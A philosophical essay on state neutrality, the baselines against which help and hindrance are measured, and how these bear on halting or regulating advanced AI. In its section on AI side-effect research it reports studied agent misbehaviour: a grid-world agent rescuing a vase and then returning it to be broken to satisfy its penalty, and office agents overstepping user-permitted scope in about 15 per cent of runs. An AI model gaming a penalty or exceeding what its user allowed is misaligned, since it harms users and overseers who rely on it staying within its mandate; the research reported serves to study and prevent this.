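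*Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (Kymlicka, 1989) defends the neutral state against critics who thought it biased towards individualistic ways of life. As Patten reports the argument, liberals should not want neutrality of effect even if a state could achieve it. When the law protects basic liberties, boring and unpopular ways of life are less likely to flourish than if it locked people into them. A fair distribution of resources makes it harder for people with expensive tastes to live as they wish. Liberals accept both results and don't think the state owes the losers special compensation.

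Lister (2015), in *Neutrality as a Basis for Minority Cultural Rights*, replies that the argument about liberties defeats a view nobody has held. The argument works if neutrality of effect guarantees equal outcomes whatever people choose. Otherwise it has to compare liberal laws with laws that lock people in, and nobody has shown that this is the right baseline. Lister thinks a defender of neutrality of effect can count roughly the direct effects of a policy, before people respond to it in their different ways, and leave aside background facts for which the public is not responsible. This protects the standard from Kymlicka's example but excludes most of what people ordinarily mean by the effects of a policy. For example, a believer who worries about a policy's effect on her grandchildren's faith is worried about how people will respond to it.

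### Those who still defend a version of it

Tahzib names only four philosophers who have resisted the general verdict. Robert Goodin and Andrew Reeve did so in a 1989 chapter on whether neutral institutions add up to a neutral state. Burleigh Wilkins defended the ideal in *A Third Principle of Justice* (1997), and Simon Clarke in *Consequential Neutrality Revivified* (2014). Tahzib reads Goodin, Reeve and Wilkins as asking that policies not make some conceptions of the good more successful, more popular or easier to live by than others.

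Tahzib, himself a perfectionist, thinks that tests of aims and reasons leave something out. Many Western states promote an official language, set a core curriculum, choose national holidays and name streets after heroes. They often adopt each policy for the sake of civic peace or social cohesion, without ranking anyone's way of life. Together, the policies promote a particular national culture, which people outside it have sometimes strongly resisted. If effects never count, nobody can object to this on grounds of neutrality. Interim rules for AI could have a similar combined effect. Each might have a sound reason, but a generation that grew up under all of them might come to see caution as the mark of a good life.

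Clarke starts from the weakness in neutral reasons that the established church exposed. He argues that a policy's neutrality must depend on some of its consequences as well as its justification. On his view, state action must not result in some people having greater opportunities than others to pursue their ideals. The state therefore has to equalise people's chances to live by their ideals, but unequal success is acceptable if it comes from what people do with equal chances.

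This deals fairly well with dull ways of life. Most of their followers may leave under free speech, but those who stay have the same opportunity as anyone else to live as they think best. It works less well for ideals that people can only pursue together, since a monastic order that cannot find novices loses opportunity as well as popularity. Expensive ideals are a greater difficulty. If a state gives equal sums to a man who wants to be a hermit and a woman who wants to found a city on Mars, the hermit has a much greater opportunity to pursue his ideal. Read literally, Clarke's formula would require the state to spend vast sums on the city. He could avoid this by defining an opportunity as a fair share of resources, but then the state would be equalising the resources people receive rather than how far those resources help them pursue their ideals.

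A defender could instead forbid only severe effects. Tahzib considers a rule that state action must not make it exceedingly difficult for anyone to live by a reasonable conception of the good. In a large society, however, somebody will hold a reasonable but highly eccentric conception that almost any law makes exceedingly difficult to live by. If the rule forbids only making a way of life virtually impossible, it permits policies that seriously disadvantage some people. Tahzib's own solution is to treat neutrality as a matter of degree.

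Denise Réaume, as Patten describes her view in *Equal Citizenship, Neutrality, and Democracy*, holds that if a law sets back someone's way of life, that person has a presumptive claim to accommodation. The claim fails if meeting it would burden other people too heavily. Patten tried out a similar view while writing his book on minority rights, *Equal Recognition*, but gave it up, partly because he thinks some burdened people have no claim at all. For example, a racist might want to receive public services in an all-white setting. Refusing him limits his ability to live by his conception of the good, but Patten doesn't think this gives the state even a weak reason to grant his request.

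His other reason comes from *Hobby Lobby*, a US Supreme Court case about a company whose religious owners objected to covering contraception in their employees' health insurance. Justice Alito suggested that the government could pay for the coverage instead. The cost to each taxpayer would be tiny, so a test that weighs the burden on the owners against the burden on everyone else might well favour the owners. Patten thinks this would excuse the owners from paying their fair share of a common cost. He concedes that Réaume could count unfairness of this kind as enough to defeat the presumption, but then fairness would decide the case rather than equality of effects.

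### Equal treatment in place of equal results

Tests of aims and reasons permit too much for defenders of neutrality, since they allow some established churches, while a strict test of effects rules out too much, since it forbids almost everything, including freedom of speech. Patten instead examines P, the policy itself. A state breaches neutrality of treatment when it accommodates some conceptions of the good more than others. A policy accommodates a conception if it can be expected to make that conception more successful when combined with the other things the conception needs.

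That definition mentions success, so neutrality of treatment could turn back into neutrality of effect. To prevent this, Patten needs a way to measure a state's inputs independently of their results. He imagines a philanthropist with money for two worthy projects. She could give each project whatever amount would bring the two as close as possible to equal success, or give them the same amount. Since these rules usually lead to different grants, it must be possible to measure her help separately from its results.

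Unequal treatment may have little effect, and equal treatment can have very unequal effects. Suppose a state taxes the goods that one way of life uses at 15 per cent and the goods that its rival uses at 25 per cent. Lawmakers may have no view about which way of life is better and no wish to promote either, and the difference may not change how many people follow each. The tax still accommodates the second way of life less. Now suppose a town opens a field to any group that signs up to play a team sport. Many residents want to play softball and very few want to play cricket, so the softball players now have somewhere to play, while the cricketers are allowed to use the field but have no realistic prospect of getting a game together. The town has given both groups exactly the same rights, and Patten counts its policy as neutral.

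Patten thinks unequal treatment is unfair because it denies people the fair opportunity for self-determination on which his theory rests. He imagines a town that puts a special tax on lacrosse to fund something essential, such as schools, because lacrosse fans are so keen that they will pay it. He thinks the fans have a good complaint, even though the town applies the same law to everyone, taxing anybody who takes up lacrosse and nobody who gives it up. An income tax reduces everyone's means of pursuing whatever they want, while the lacrosse tax burdens one pursuit that has no essential connection with justice.

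He describes three general strategies by which a state could treat conceptions equally:

- **Privatization**, which Patten considers the purest of the three, keeps the state out as far as possible. It makes general rules and otherwise neither helps nor hinders the activities that people care about. Examples are basic liberties, the separation of church and state, and the use of markets to distribute goods.
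- **Generic entanglement** involves the state in things that nearly every way of life needs. A fire service that protects a synagogue helps its members, but the same service protects everyone else's buildings and they value it too. Schools and health care are less pure examples, because only a core of what they offer is useful to everybody.
- **Evenhandedness** gives different groups comparable help, each in its own way. If a town builds a skateboard park, it does its best to provide skating rinks, swimming pools and squash courts for people who prefer those.

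Montefiore's younger child would probably not be satisfied with any of them. Patten raises the worry himself, remarking that standing by while a bully beats up somebody weaker is an odd way of not taking sides. If it matters that people can live by their own values, perhaps the state should aim at equal success. Patten replies that the town would then have to raise cricket to the level of softball, or bring softball down, and most people would find that absurd. He argues that people who already have a fair share of resources and accommodation should take responsibility for having ends that are unpopular or hard to achieve. He admits that this does not prove his case, because it assumes that justice is about the resources people receive, and some philosophers think it is at least partly about how well people's lives go.

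Chiara Cordelli raises a different objection, that the standard misses purely symbolic favouritism. Italian courtrooms display crucifixes, and a taxpayer-funded chaplain opens each session of the US Senate with a prayer. These practices favour Christianity, but they hardly reduce anyone's opportunities. Patten had thought of them as something like a tax on people outside the favoured religion, who must put up with a message of exclusion. He now adds fair access to the state's symbolic resources to the values on which his theory rests.

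Tahzib thinks the revised standard is too strict. He argues that if a state-funded Christmas tree undermines the opportunity to live a non-Christian life, a state-funded advertisement for National Health Service jobs must undermine the opportunity to work outside medicine. The comparison is fair if Patten still claims that symbols take away opportunities. It is weaker against the value Patten has added, because people in other professions do not take a job advertisement to mean that the country belongs to somebody else.

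### Whether equal treatment needs neutral reasons

Lister's main objection concerns the foundations of Patten's theory. He points out that the example of the established church shows only that neutral reasons are not enough. A state may still need them. Patten's own starting point is not neutral, and if Patten places no restriction on the reasons people may use to justify the foundations, a perfectionist can use her own. She might hold that interesting, meaningful work is much more important to a good life than wealth, and that justice therefore requires a fair opportunity to flourish through such work. Once the economy provides that opportunity, she can treat all conceptions of the good equally. She has then accepted neutrality of treatment while building a contested view of the good life into her idea of justice. Lister suspects that only a prior commitment to neutral justification would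 exclude this.

In *Equal Recognition*, Patten (2015) says his case against perfectionism is a substantive argument about fairness and does not rely on any rule about which reasons are public. Some people care more about leisure than about meaningful work. A perfectionist may hope they will change, but some won't, and her version of justice may leave them with fewer resources and opportunities to pursue the ends they have. Patten thinks this is unfair to them even if they are mistaken about the good life.

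This shows that Patten can oppose the perfectionist without adopting neutrality of justification, but not that he can persuade her. She believes people are entitled to a fair chance at a good life, while he believes they are entitled to a fair chance at the life they happen to want. Anyone who defends a long reflection on Patten's grounds should expect the same deadlock with people who think a society owes its children the truth.

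The two kinds of neutrality may work better together. Cordelli imagines a state that treats all conceptions of the good equally because it believes that God commands it to. Patten finds this motive a little troubling, but not enough to make him abandon the law, and he accepts that a separate principle could condemn the motive. Lister is willing to call an established church neutral if the balance of public reasons supports it. Patten does not object to that use of the word, but points out that Lister will then need another word for the difference between a state that favours some religions and a state that tries not to.

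### One reversibility test for every project

Suppose a treaty bans the use of advanced AI for any project unless its organisers can show that later generations could undo the results within fifty years, at a cost they could bear. The same officials apply the same standard of proof to everyone. A conservation trust wants to use AI to manage a river, and an order of monks wants help translating its scriptures. A settlers' society wants to send out self-copying probes to prepare planets around other stars, and another group wants to create conscious digital minds, which nobody could later undo without killing them. The trust and the monks pass the test, but the settlers and the makers of minds fail it however carefully they plan, because nobody could undo what they want to do.

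The effects are plainly unequal, but a supporter of the treaty might say that it treats everyone equally, as the town did when it opened its field. However, the cricketers were allowed to play and lacked only other cricketers, whereas the settlers may have people, money and rockets and lack only permission. The treaty is more like a rule that opens the field to any sport whose matches finish within two hours. That rule applies to every team and doesn't mention cricket, but it keeps cricket off the field nearly as well as a ban would.

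Patten's lacrosse tax counts against the idea that applying one rule to everyone is enough for neutral treatment. Lister reaches a similar conclusion with the example of a philanthropist who gives equal sums for extracurricular activities to a school in a rich neighbourhood and a school in a poor one. The poor school will struggle to raise any other money, so giving both schools the same sum may not treat them equally. Patten replies that his principle requires equal treatment for conceptions of the good, and that Lister writes as if it were about persons. That reply does not defend the treaty against this objection, because the treaty treats all persons alike but permits some conceptions of the good and blocks others.

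The supporter might next say that the test does not single out settlers. If the monks' faith had required them to launch the probes, the monks would have failed too. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has proposed a standard of this kind, which Patten discusses as neutrality of disposition. It lets a state accommodate one commitment more than another so long as it would do the opposite if the relevant facts were reversed. Patten worries that this would excuse a football referee who favours the losing team to make the match more exciting, provided he would favour the other team if it were losing. The settlers can accept that the drafters bear them no ill will and still point out that the treaty stops them and not the monks.

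Generic entanglement is a better defence of the treaty. Almost everyone has reason to want protection from other people's irreversible projects. Even the settlers would not want a rival to claim every nearby star first. In that respect the test resembles a fire service. But a town could also prevent fires by banning forges, which would make everyone safer while only the blacksmiths lost their way of life. The treaty likewise protects people in general but puts most of the burden on a few of them.

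So applying the same test to everyone does not accommodate conceptions of the good equally when some require irreversible acts and others do not, though this doesn't make the test unfair in every case. Patten holds that people cannot complain that their opportunity is unfair when a limit on them is necessary to protect the equal standing of others, and this was his answer to the racist. If the probes would take whole star systems out of everyone else's reach, the settlers are in a similar position, although their ideal is not hateful.

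The treaty is harder to justify to people whose irreversible acts affect only themselves. A group of adults might want AI to design a treatment to permanently remove their capacity for anger, because they believe a life without anger is holier. They take no options from anybody else, so for them the test is much like the lacrosse tax. The drafters could meet this complaint by testing only for irreversible effects on people who have not agreed to them. The treaty would still treat the settlers less favourably than the monks, but it would no longer burden people whose projects threaten nobody.

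It is also doubtful that anyone would apply one test to everything. Having a child, felling an ancient forest and letting a language die are all irreversible. A treaty that covered all of these would bring ordinary life to a stop, so its drafters would make exceptions, probably for the irreversible acts that seemed normal to them. A couple who used AI to help them conceive would not need official approval, while a group that wanted to create a digital child would have to prove that somebody could undo it. The number of digital minds, or the speed at which people could copy them, might justify the difference. But the drafters would have to make that case, and could no longer defend the treaty by saying that it treated everyone the same.

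Evenhandedness suggests how the treaty might compensate the groups it burdens most. Governments could fund crewed stations that can come home, set aside a share of the resources of space, or promise to decide about settlement by a fixed date. For public services in minority languages, Patten argues for spending the same amount per speaker on each language, even if a small group then gets less for its money. By that rule, ten thousand settlers would receive ten thousand ordinary shares, which would pay for little of an interstellar programme, and Patten's theory would give them no claim to more. A fixed date would help younger settlers, but someone who was seventy when the treaty came into force and had hoped to see the launch would get almost nothing from a promise to decide in fifty years.

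## The baseline from which help and hindrance are measured

The settlers who want to send probes to other stars say that the reversibility treaty hinders them. A supporter of the treaty could reply that it takes away nothing the settlers have now, since nobody has ever been able to launch such probes. That is true, but the treaty ends a project the settlers could otherwise have carried out in thirty years' time. The claim that the treaty hinders them is neither true nor false until the speaker says which situation they are comparing it with.

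Claims about equal effects also need a baseline, a state of affairs that counts as neither help nor hindrance. Anyone free to choose the baseline can make any policy count as neutral by choosing the world under that policy, since measured against that world the policy helps and hinders nobody. If moving from one baseline to another would help some conceptions of the good more than others, no policy can be neutral relative to both.

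### Uruguay and the war between Somalia and Ethiopia

Raz's example, which Iwasa quotes, is Uruguay during a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Uruguay had no trade or other relations with either country, though it could have established them with both. Suppose it could have supplied goods that both armies could use but only one was short of. If withholding help counts as hindering, Uruguay was hindering the country with the shortage and had to start supplying that country to be neutral. But as neutrality is ordinarily understood, Uruguay would have broken it by starting to send one side militarily useful goods after the fighting began.

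The two verdicts depend on different baselines. Staying out is neutral if the baseline is what Uruguay was doing before the war, but it hurts the side with the shortage more if the baseline is what each side would have had with all the help Uruguay could give. On Iwasa's reading, Raz concluded that there are always rival baselines with conflicting results and "no rational grounds to prefer one to the others".

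Sadurski thought there were grounds in this case, because countries go to war with rational expectations about their resources, based on what they know of their allies and suppliers. Neither Somalia nor Ethiopia was counting on Uruguay, so Uruguay didn't hinder either of them by staying out. On his account, Uruguay would have hindered Somalia if it had sold Somalia grain for years and stopped when the war began, because Somalia would have been counting on the grain.

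Iwasa replies that rational people can form different expectations in the same circumstances because they start from different assumptions. One government might expect a distant country to stay out of its war, while another expects any country with a surplus to sell to whoever will pay. Expectations therefore can't settle every case, but they may still settle some, and most observers would probably agree about Uruguay.

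Expectations about AI are much less settled. An investor may expect superintelligence within five years, while a farming community expects its grandchildren to live much as it does. If their expectations set the baseline, a halt takes a great deal from the investor and nothing from the farmers. Companies could also shift the baseline in their favour by promising more, since every promise people reasonably believed would add to what a halt took away. A government could do the reverse by announcing a halt ten years in advance. By the time the halt began, everyone would expect it, so by Sadurski's test it would hinder nobody.

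### Existing holdings as a starting point

American lawyers have long argued about a baseline of this kind. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers' working hours. In "Lochner's Legacy" (1987), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein faulted the Court's choice of baseline, whereas critics had usually complained that the judges overstepped their role. As Bernstein (2003) summarises the argument in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, the justices treated the market order created by the common law as part of nature and measured government action against it. They therefore saw a law as neutral if it left existing holdings alone and as taking sides if it redistributed them.

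Sunstein later called this "status quo neutrality" and rejected it in *The Partial Constitution*. He argued that ownership is a product of law. A bakery owner can require employees to work fourteen-hour days only because courts will enforce his title to the bakery. A government that declines to limit working hours is still enforcing one set of rules, and Sunstein thought it should justify those rules to citizens just as it would new ones. Similarly, a government that "leaves AI alone" protects the developers' trade secrets, enforces their contracts for chips and keeps trespassers out of their data centres.

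Bernstein disputes the history, arguing that the justices did not regard the common law as natural, were not trying to preserve a natural distribution of wealth, and did not abandon *Lochner* because they had found a mistake about baselines. In *Reply*, Sunstein (2003) conceded that his article was not legal history, but he still saw a close connection between the Court's use of common-law baselines and its narrow view of what states could regulate. Even if Bernstein is right about the justices, existing property holdings depend on law, so the argument against treating them as natural still applies.

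*Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, Bennett's review of Sunstein's book, raises a more serious difficulty. Bennett notes that Sunstein himself defends existing property because it protects people's expectations, encourages them to plan and invest, and makes them less dependent on the state. Sunstein also proposes much heavier regulation for broadcasters than for newspapers, which Bennett can explain only by Sunstein's respect for the way American law already treats them. Sunstein isn't contradicting himself, because he accepts the status quo where independent reasons support it. But Bennett is right that an appeal to "reason" doesn't supply another baseline, because people who disagree about what everyone is entitled to will also disagree about where to start measuring.

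Bennett adds a practical problem that would also affect interim rules for AI. If officials judge each new restriction on property separately, many small, reasonable restrictions could together destroy the security that made property worth protecting. If they judge all the restrictions together, they have to reconsider the existing ones every time they add another.

### Three things "the status quo" can mean

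Different outcomes can count as the status quo by different criteria, as Nebel (2015) points out in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*. For someone who drinks Coca-Cola, for example, keeping the brand is different from keeping the taste. A halt to superintelligence can naturally be described as keeping the status quo while people decide, but with AI that phrase can mean at least three things.

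The baseline can be the present state, held fixed. Measured from there, a halt is close to neutral in effect, because it gives the religious community that wants no superintelligence nothing new and takes away nothing that the patient hoping for an AI-discovered cure has today. But nobody can freeze the present. The patient's illness will get worse, and schools and businesses will keep finding new uses for the AI systems they already have.

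The baseline can also be a continuation of the present trend. The patient may reasonably see further progress as part of that trend, and from this baseline a halt hinders him and helps the community. But somebody has to choose which trend to extend and the years to measure it over. The patient can expect much less if medical progress continues as it has since 1950 than if AI progress continues as it has since 2023. For the community, the most important trend might be falling attendance at worship, which a halt would not obviously change.

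The baseline can also be the world as it would be without the policy. Using it requires a forecast of what everyone else would do, which may differ greatly from the trend. Without a treaty, companies might race faster, or several countries might ban superintelligence on their own. A system that nobody could control might kill everyone, in which case the halt helps both the patient and the community, who would otherwise be dead. "Without the policy" is also ambiguous, since the alternative to this treaty might be no treaty or a weaker one that the same governments would have signed.

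The world without the policy is the best of these baselines for measuring effects, because only it separates what the policy does from what would have happened anyway. But people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will forecast that world differently, so they will still disagree about whom the halt helps, even if they agree on this baseline and on what "help" means.

### Baselines in research on AI side effects

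Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to stop AI agents from doing incidental damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, worked with agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. At every step they subtracted a penalty for disturbing the world:

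total reward = r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the reward for the task when the agent takes action a_t in state s_t, and d is the distance between the resulting state and a baseline state, s′. The number β sets how much the penalty for that distance counts. If β is well chosen, the agent will walk round a vase to avoid a penalty but will still break eggs when its task is to make an omelette. Measuring d is a separate problem, and the study's main measures concern what an agent could still reach or achieve from each state.

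Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in small simulated grid worlds. They scored the agent 1 for the behaviour the designers wanted and 0 for the behaviour the designers wanted to prevent.

- **The starting state** is the world as it was when the agent began. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and the agent has to reach a goal square. It can get there just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With this baseline and either of the main measures, the agent scored 0, because it took the sushi off the belt. Nobody can uneat a meal, so eating it would have moved the world permanently away from its starting state.
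- **Inaction** is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the beginning. This solved the sushi problem, since the person would have eaten anyway. In another test, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a disturbance. Under many versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. Versions that penalised only irreversible losses avoided this, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible.
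- **Stepwise inaction** is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent pays for each effect once, when it causes it, and has no reason to undo a rescue later. With this baseline it behaved well in both tests.

Stepwise inaction has its own weaknesses. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage has become part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues dealt with this by comparing how both worlds would unfold if the agent did nothing more. They had no general solution for cases like an agent driving a car along a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes and the passenger's coffee spills, so the agent is not penalized for spilling it.

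Each of these failures has a counterpart in policy. A government that took the present state as its baseline would have reason to prevent its citizens' ordinary irreversible acts, as the agent did with the sushi. The inaction baseline corresponds to the world without the policy. If a halt happened to save a dying craft, that would count as help, and neutrality of effect would oddly require the government to help rival ways of life equally or let the craft die. Under stepwise inaction, a government that renewed a halt every year would count only what the latest renewal changed, and would treat forty years of slow change in how people lived as part of the baseline.

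*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) compares the same three baselines and adopts stepwise inaction, partly because it doesn't penalize an agent for doing nothing. This in effect accepts the ordinary view of Uruguay, that staying out is never a hindrance. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), penalties of this kind apply only to relatively simple environments such as these grids, largely because they require the agent to observe the state of the world.

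Other recent work has asked who should set the baseline. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm of an AI's decision by how much better things would have gone under a default decision, so changing the default changes the harm. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a contract that fixes the default for each kind of action in advance, so the agent's operator cannot pick a more convenient one after seeing the cost. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for deleting a database table is recording the proposal without carrying it out. The drafters of a treaty could similarly state their baseline before they knew which groups would gain from it. Nobody could then have chosen the baseline to get a particular result, though it could still be wrong.

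A different approach uses what the user permitted as the baseline, instead of inaction. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of 11 AI models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. If a user asks an agent to cancel one meeting in a series and it also cancels the rest, the extra cancellations count as a side effect, whether or not they harm anyone. The agents overstepped in 15.2 per cent of all runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs in which they achieved the user's goal. This baseline is a set of entitlements, like Sunstein's property rules, and the test's designers call it an "auditable default rather than a universally correct boundary". It works in an office because the user has the authority to say what the agent may do, but in a dispute over a halt, people disagree about who has that authority.

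Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, add a second reference point. Their baseline value is the value people would get, starting from today's world, if nobody deployed the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase brings the outcome below this baseline, but not far below. To measure how far an outcome falls, they define "orthogonal value" as the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, such as a world whose state changes at random at every step. Orthogonal value is usually much lower than baseline value, because people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves. An agent that brings the world closer to orthogonal value has undone more of that work.

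This helps to distinguish a setback from ruin, which merely saying that a policy hinders someone does not do. It can't establish that a policy is neutral between conceptions of the good, because Marklund and colleagues measure both values by the preferences of the agent's designer. A hermit and a settler would assign different values to the same world without the agent.

AI companies face a version of this problem when they decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many of them estimate "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to a baseline, but they choose different baselines. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models. If every company did this, each release could add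 a little risk to a baseline that the previous release had already raised. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that total risk could grow exponentially in this way. Stepwise inaction has the same flaw, since earlier effects become part of the baseline and nobody counts them again.

One alternative is to compare a new model with a world that has no language models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends this, but adds that no such baseline exists for loss of control over AI, presumably because nobody can lose control of systems that don't exist. The same difficulty arises for conceptions of the good that depend on AI. Someone whose ideal is to merge with a machine could not achieve it at all in a world without AI, so even a very restrictive policy could not hinder him relative to that baseline.

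### Whether delay is neutral

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics and ethics of AI, has argued that delaying AI "is not a neutral choice". Supporters of delay compare delay with a future in which AI replaces humanity. Barnett points out that without advanced AI, everyone alive today will still die and be replaced by younger humans. The present generation can accept that, or it can develop AI, which risks replacement by machines but offers a chance of much longer lives and more power to act on its own values. He thinks delay seems to preserve options only to someone who believes the human species' values are special.

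Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued more narrowly that delay preserves options from a person's own perspective only to the extent that she expects humanity to share that perspective and choose reasonably. Greenblatt expects more from human choices than he thought Barnett did. He understood Barnett to think that people would spend nearly everything on consumption with little moral worth of its own, so most of the value would lie in the minds of the AI workers producing the goods. Barnett at first called this roughly accurate, then withdrew his endorsement. He said his main point was that, from a utilitarian standpoint, consumption by AIs does not differ much from consumption by humans.

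Another commenter objected that many people do think humans are preferable, and that anyone who disagrees should be very careful about acting on that disagreement. That is a good reason not to impose Barnett's view on everyone. But it doesn't make delay neutral, because whether a policy favours a conception of the good doesn't depend on how many people hold it.

Barnett is right that the baseline for delay can't be a world in which everyone now alive stays alive. A thirty-year halt may permanently close every remaining option for an old or sick person. Whether delay keeps options open therefore depends on whose options they are. It may keep them open for humanity as a continuing group. Replacement by the next generation also differs from replacement by AI, because parents raise their successors and live alongside them for decades. A supporter of delay can reasonably give weight to that continuity,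 but this is a judgment about what is worth continuing, and some utilitarians would reject it.

Barnett's argument means that supporters of delay can't treat their own baseline as neutral, as they sometimes do, but it doesn't make faster development neutral either. The longer lives he mentions are only a possibility, and if AI killed everyone, the patient waiting for a cure would lose his remaining years.

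### Bias towards the status quo and reasons to keep what exists

People may choose the present as their baseline simply because it is familiar. Nebel defines status quo bias as a disposition to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo. In experiments, people choose an option more often when the experimenter describes it as the existing arrangement. Someone probably has the bias if she would stop preferring an outcome after learning that it was not the status quo.

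Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a "Reversal Test" to detect irrational preferences for the status quo. If someone opposes a change in one direction, the test is whether she would welcome a change in the other. If she wouldn't, she has to explain why the present level happens to be about right. For example, one could ask someone who opposes more capable AI whether she would like today's models replaced with those of 2022. If she says yes, she isn't attached to the present level. If she says no, she may still have reasonable grounds for preferring it. Nebel says that the burdens of changing over, uncertainty about the alternative and the effort of deciding often count in favour of the status quo. Going back would disrupt everyone who now relies on the newer models, and going forward involves a kind of uncertainty that going back does not.

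Nebel argues that a preference for the status quo can be rational even for people who fail the Reversal Test. He relies on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that people have reason to preserve existing valuable things, even when they could replace them with things of equal or greater value. In the Book of Job, for example, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. The new children don't make up for the old ones, and Job has reason to regret the exchange. Nebel calls this argument only a partial rescue, since the benefits of a change may still outweigh the reason to preserve what exists.

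The principle does not protect everything that exists. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost, with every sign changed and every driver's memory adjusted. Many people would say that the present arrangement gives Parliament no reason to refuse, probably because driving on the left has no value of its own. Much of the present state of AI is like this. One company's lead over another, or the current rules on who may mine asteroids, is not worth preserving merely because it already exists. A living language or a religious community is more like Job's family. A supporter of open options who appeals to Cohen's principle should therefore name the things she wants to keep rather than treat the whole of the present as her baseline.

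She would also have to accept that Cohen's principle is itself a contested view about value, since someone who cares only about the total amount of good in the world sees no loss in an equal exchange. The principle also applies to people now alive, who are existing things of value too. If a halt means that some of them die of diseases AI could have cured and a new generation takes their place, the principle gives reason to regret that replacement, just as Job had reason to regret the replacement of his children.

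## Whether options can be measured without ranking them

Choosing a baseline still leaves open what to measure. Someone who claims that a halt would leave humanity with more options than a race to superintelligence has to say what counts as one option and what makes one set of options larger than another. If she lists the options worth having, she has judged between ends after all. She might do better to measure general means, such as money and liberty, that people can use for almost any end. Or she might count the outcomes people could bring about, whether or not anyone wants them.

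### Primary goods and the charge of individualism

Rawls wanted to compare citizens' shares without judging how they live, so he measured their means. He called these means "primary goods", which a rational person has reason to want because they help with almost any plan of life. The ones that social institutions distribute are basic rights and freedoms, opportunities and powers, money and property, and the social conditions for self-respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* counts income and wealth among the "all-purpose means" of which Rawls's principles guarantee everyone a minimum.

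Two critics argued in 1973 that these goods are less all-purpose than they look, and Piper summarises both in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*. Adina Schwartz objected to the assumption that people behind the veil of ignorance would prefer more primary goods to fewer. She thought it would lead to a society based on a preference for more wealth, which someone who later discovered she was a socialist could not accept. Nagel thought the concept of primary goods favours individualist conceptions of the good over those that depend on how people are related to one another. People behind the veil might therefore commit themselves to arrangements that violate their deepest convictions.

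A painter can use her income to rent a studio on her own. Someone who wants to live in a society without private property can't buy that, however large his income, because everyone else would have to live that way too. Doubling both incomes would help the painter a good deal but would hardly help him. He may still find the money useful, so Rawls can still say that everyone has reason to want it, but it is not equally useful to everyone.

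Rawls argued in "Fairness to Goodness" (1975) that primary goods suit people conceived as free and equal, who can revise their ends, and that fairness to such people does not require every conception of the good to do equally well. He also denied that a just society would push people into individualism, since citizens who share a faith or want to own things in common are free to form associations. He doubted that anyone should regret the passing of a way of life that could not keep its followers under equal liberty and toleration. In 1988 he was still answering the charge, and listed the idea that his view is "arbitrarily biased in favor of individualism" among misunderstandings of it. Kymlicka found three versions of the charge and thought each misread liberal theory, though he granted that the critics had raised important questions about culture and the state.

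The reply works well for a commune of willing members, who can pool their incomes and live as they like, but less well for someone who wants the whole society to give up private property. Rawls can reasonably answer that such a person has no claim on other people's participation, but he would then be conceding that primary goods serve some ideals better than others.

Piper points out that both objections treat the people behind the veil as the same people who later live in the society they chose and could regret the choice. If the veil is only a way of modelling fairness, nobody leaves it and discovers that she is a socialist. Real socialists can still complain that the resulting institutions suit them badly, so a simpler version of the objection remains.

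Buchanan's *Revisability and Rational Choice* also set out to answer Rawls's critics. The idea of revisability in its title suggests a reason to want primary goods even if they serve one's present ends poorly, since people change their minds and liberty and money are easy to redirect. The case for keeping humanity's options open is roughly the same. But a nun who has taken permanent vows may regard readiness to revise them as a failing, and flexible resources are worth less to her than to someone who is still choosing.

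### Primary goods for a whole society

MacAskill extends Rawls's idea from people to societies. He defines "societal primary goods" as things that would benefit a society "whatever futures people in that society are aiming towards". The provisional list that Forethought published has five: abundance, knowledge and technology, enough coordination to prevent war and other destructive competition, gains from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. Open options are on a separate list of conditions that help a society steer itself.

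Abundance is the obvious item to test on an ascetic community, whose members believe that owning little brings them closer to God. Even if a monk refuses his share of income, his monastery is still surrounded by a wealthy society. When nobody outside is poor, the monks have nobody to feed, and each new recruit gives up far more by joining than earlier recruits did. MacAskill could reply that a rich society can easily afford to leave monasteries alone. That would protect the monks' liberty, but abundance still wouldn't benefit them.

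Knowledge is even harder to refuse, because a society can't easily unlearn it. Once people know how to create digital minds, a community that thinks nobody should know this can no longer have the world it wanted, even if the law forbids using the knowledge. In this case, gaining knowledge closes an option, even though knowledge is supposedly an all-purpose good.

The ability to coordinate helps almost everyone, except perhaps a movement that expects to win a war. But institutions strong enough to prevent wars may also be strong enough to enforce one conception of the good, so people who expect to be in a permanent minority have reason to want less coordination.

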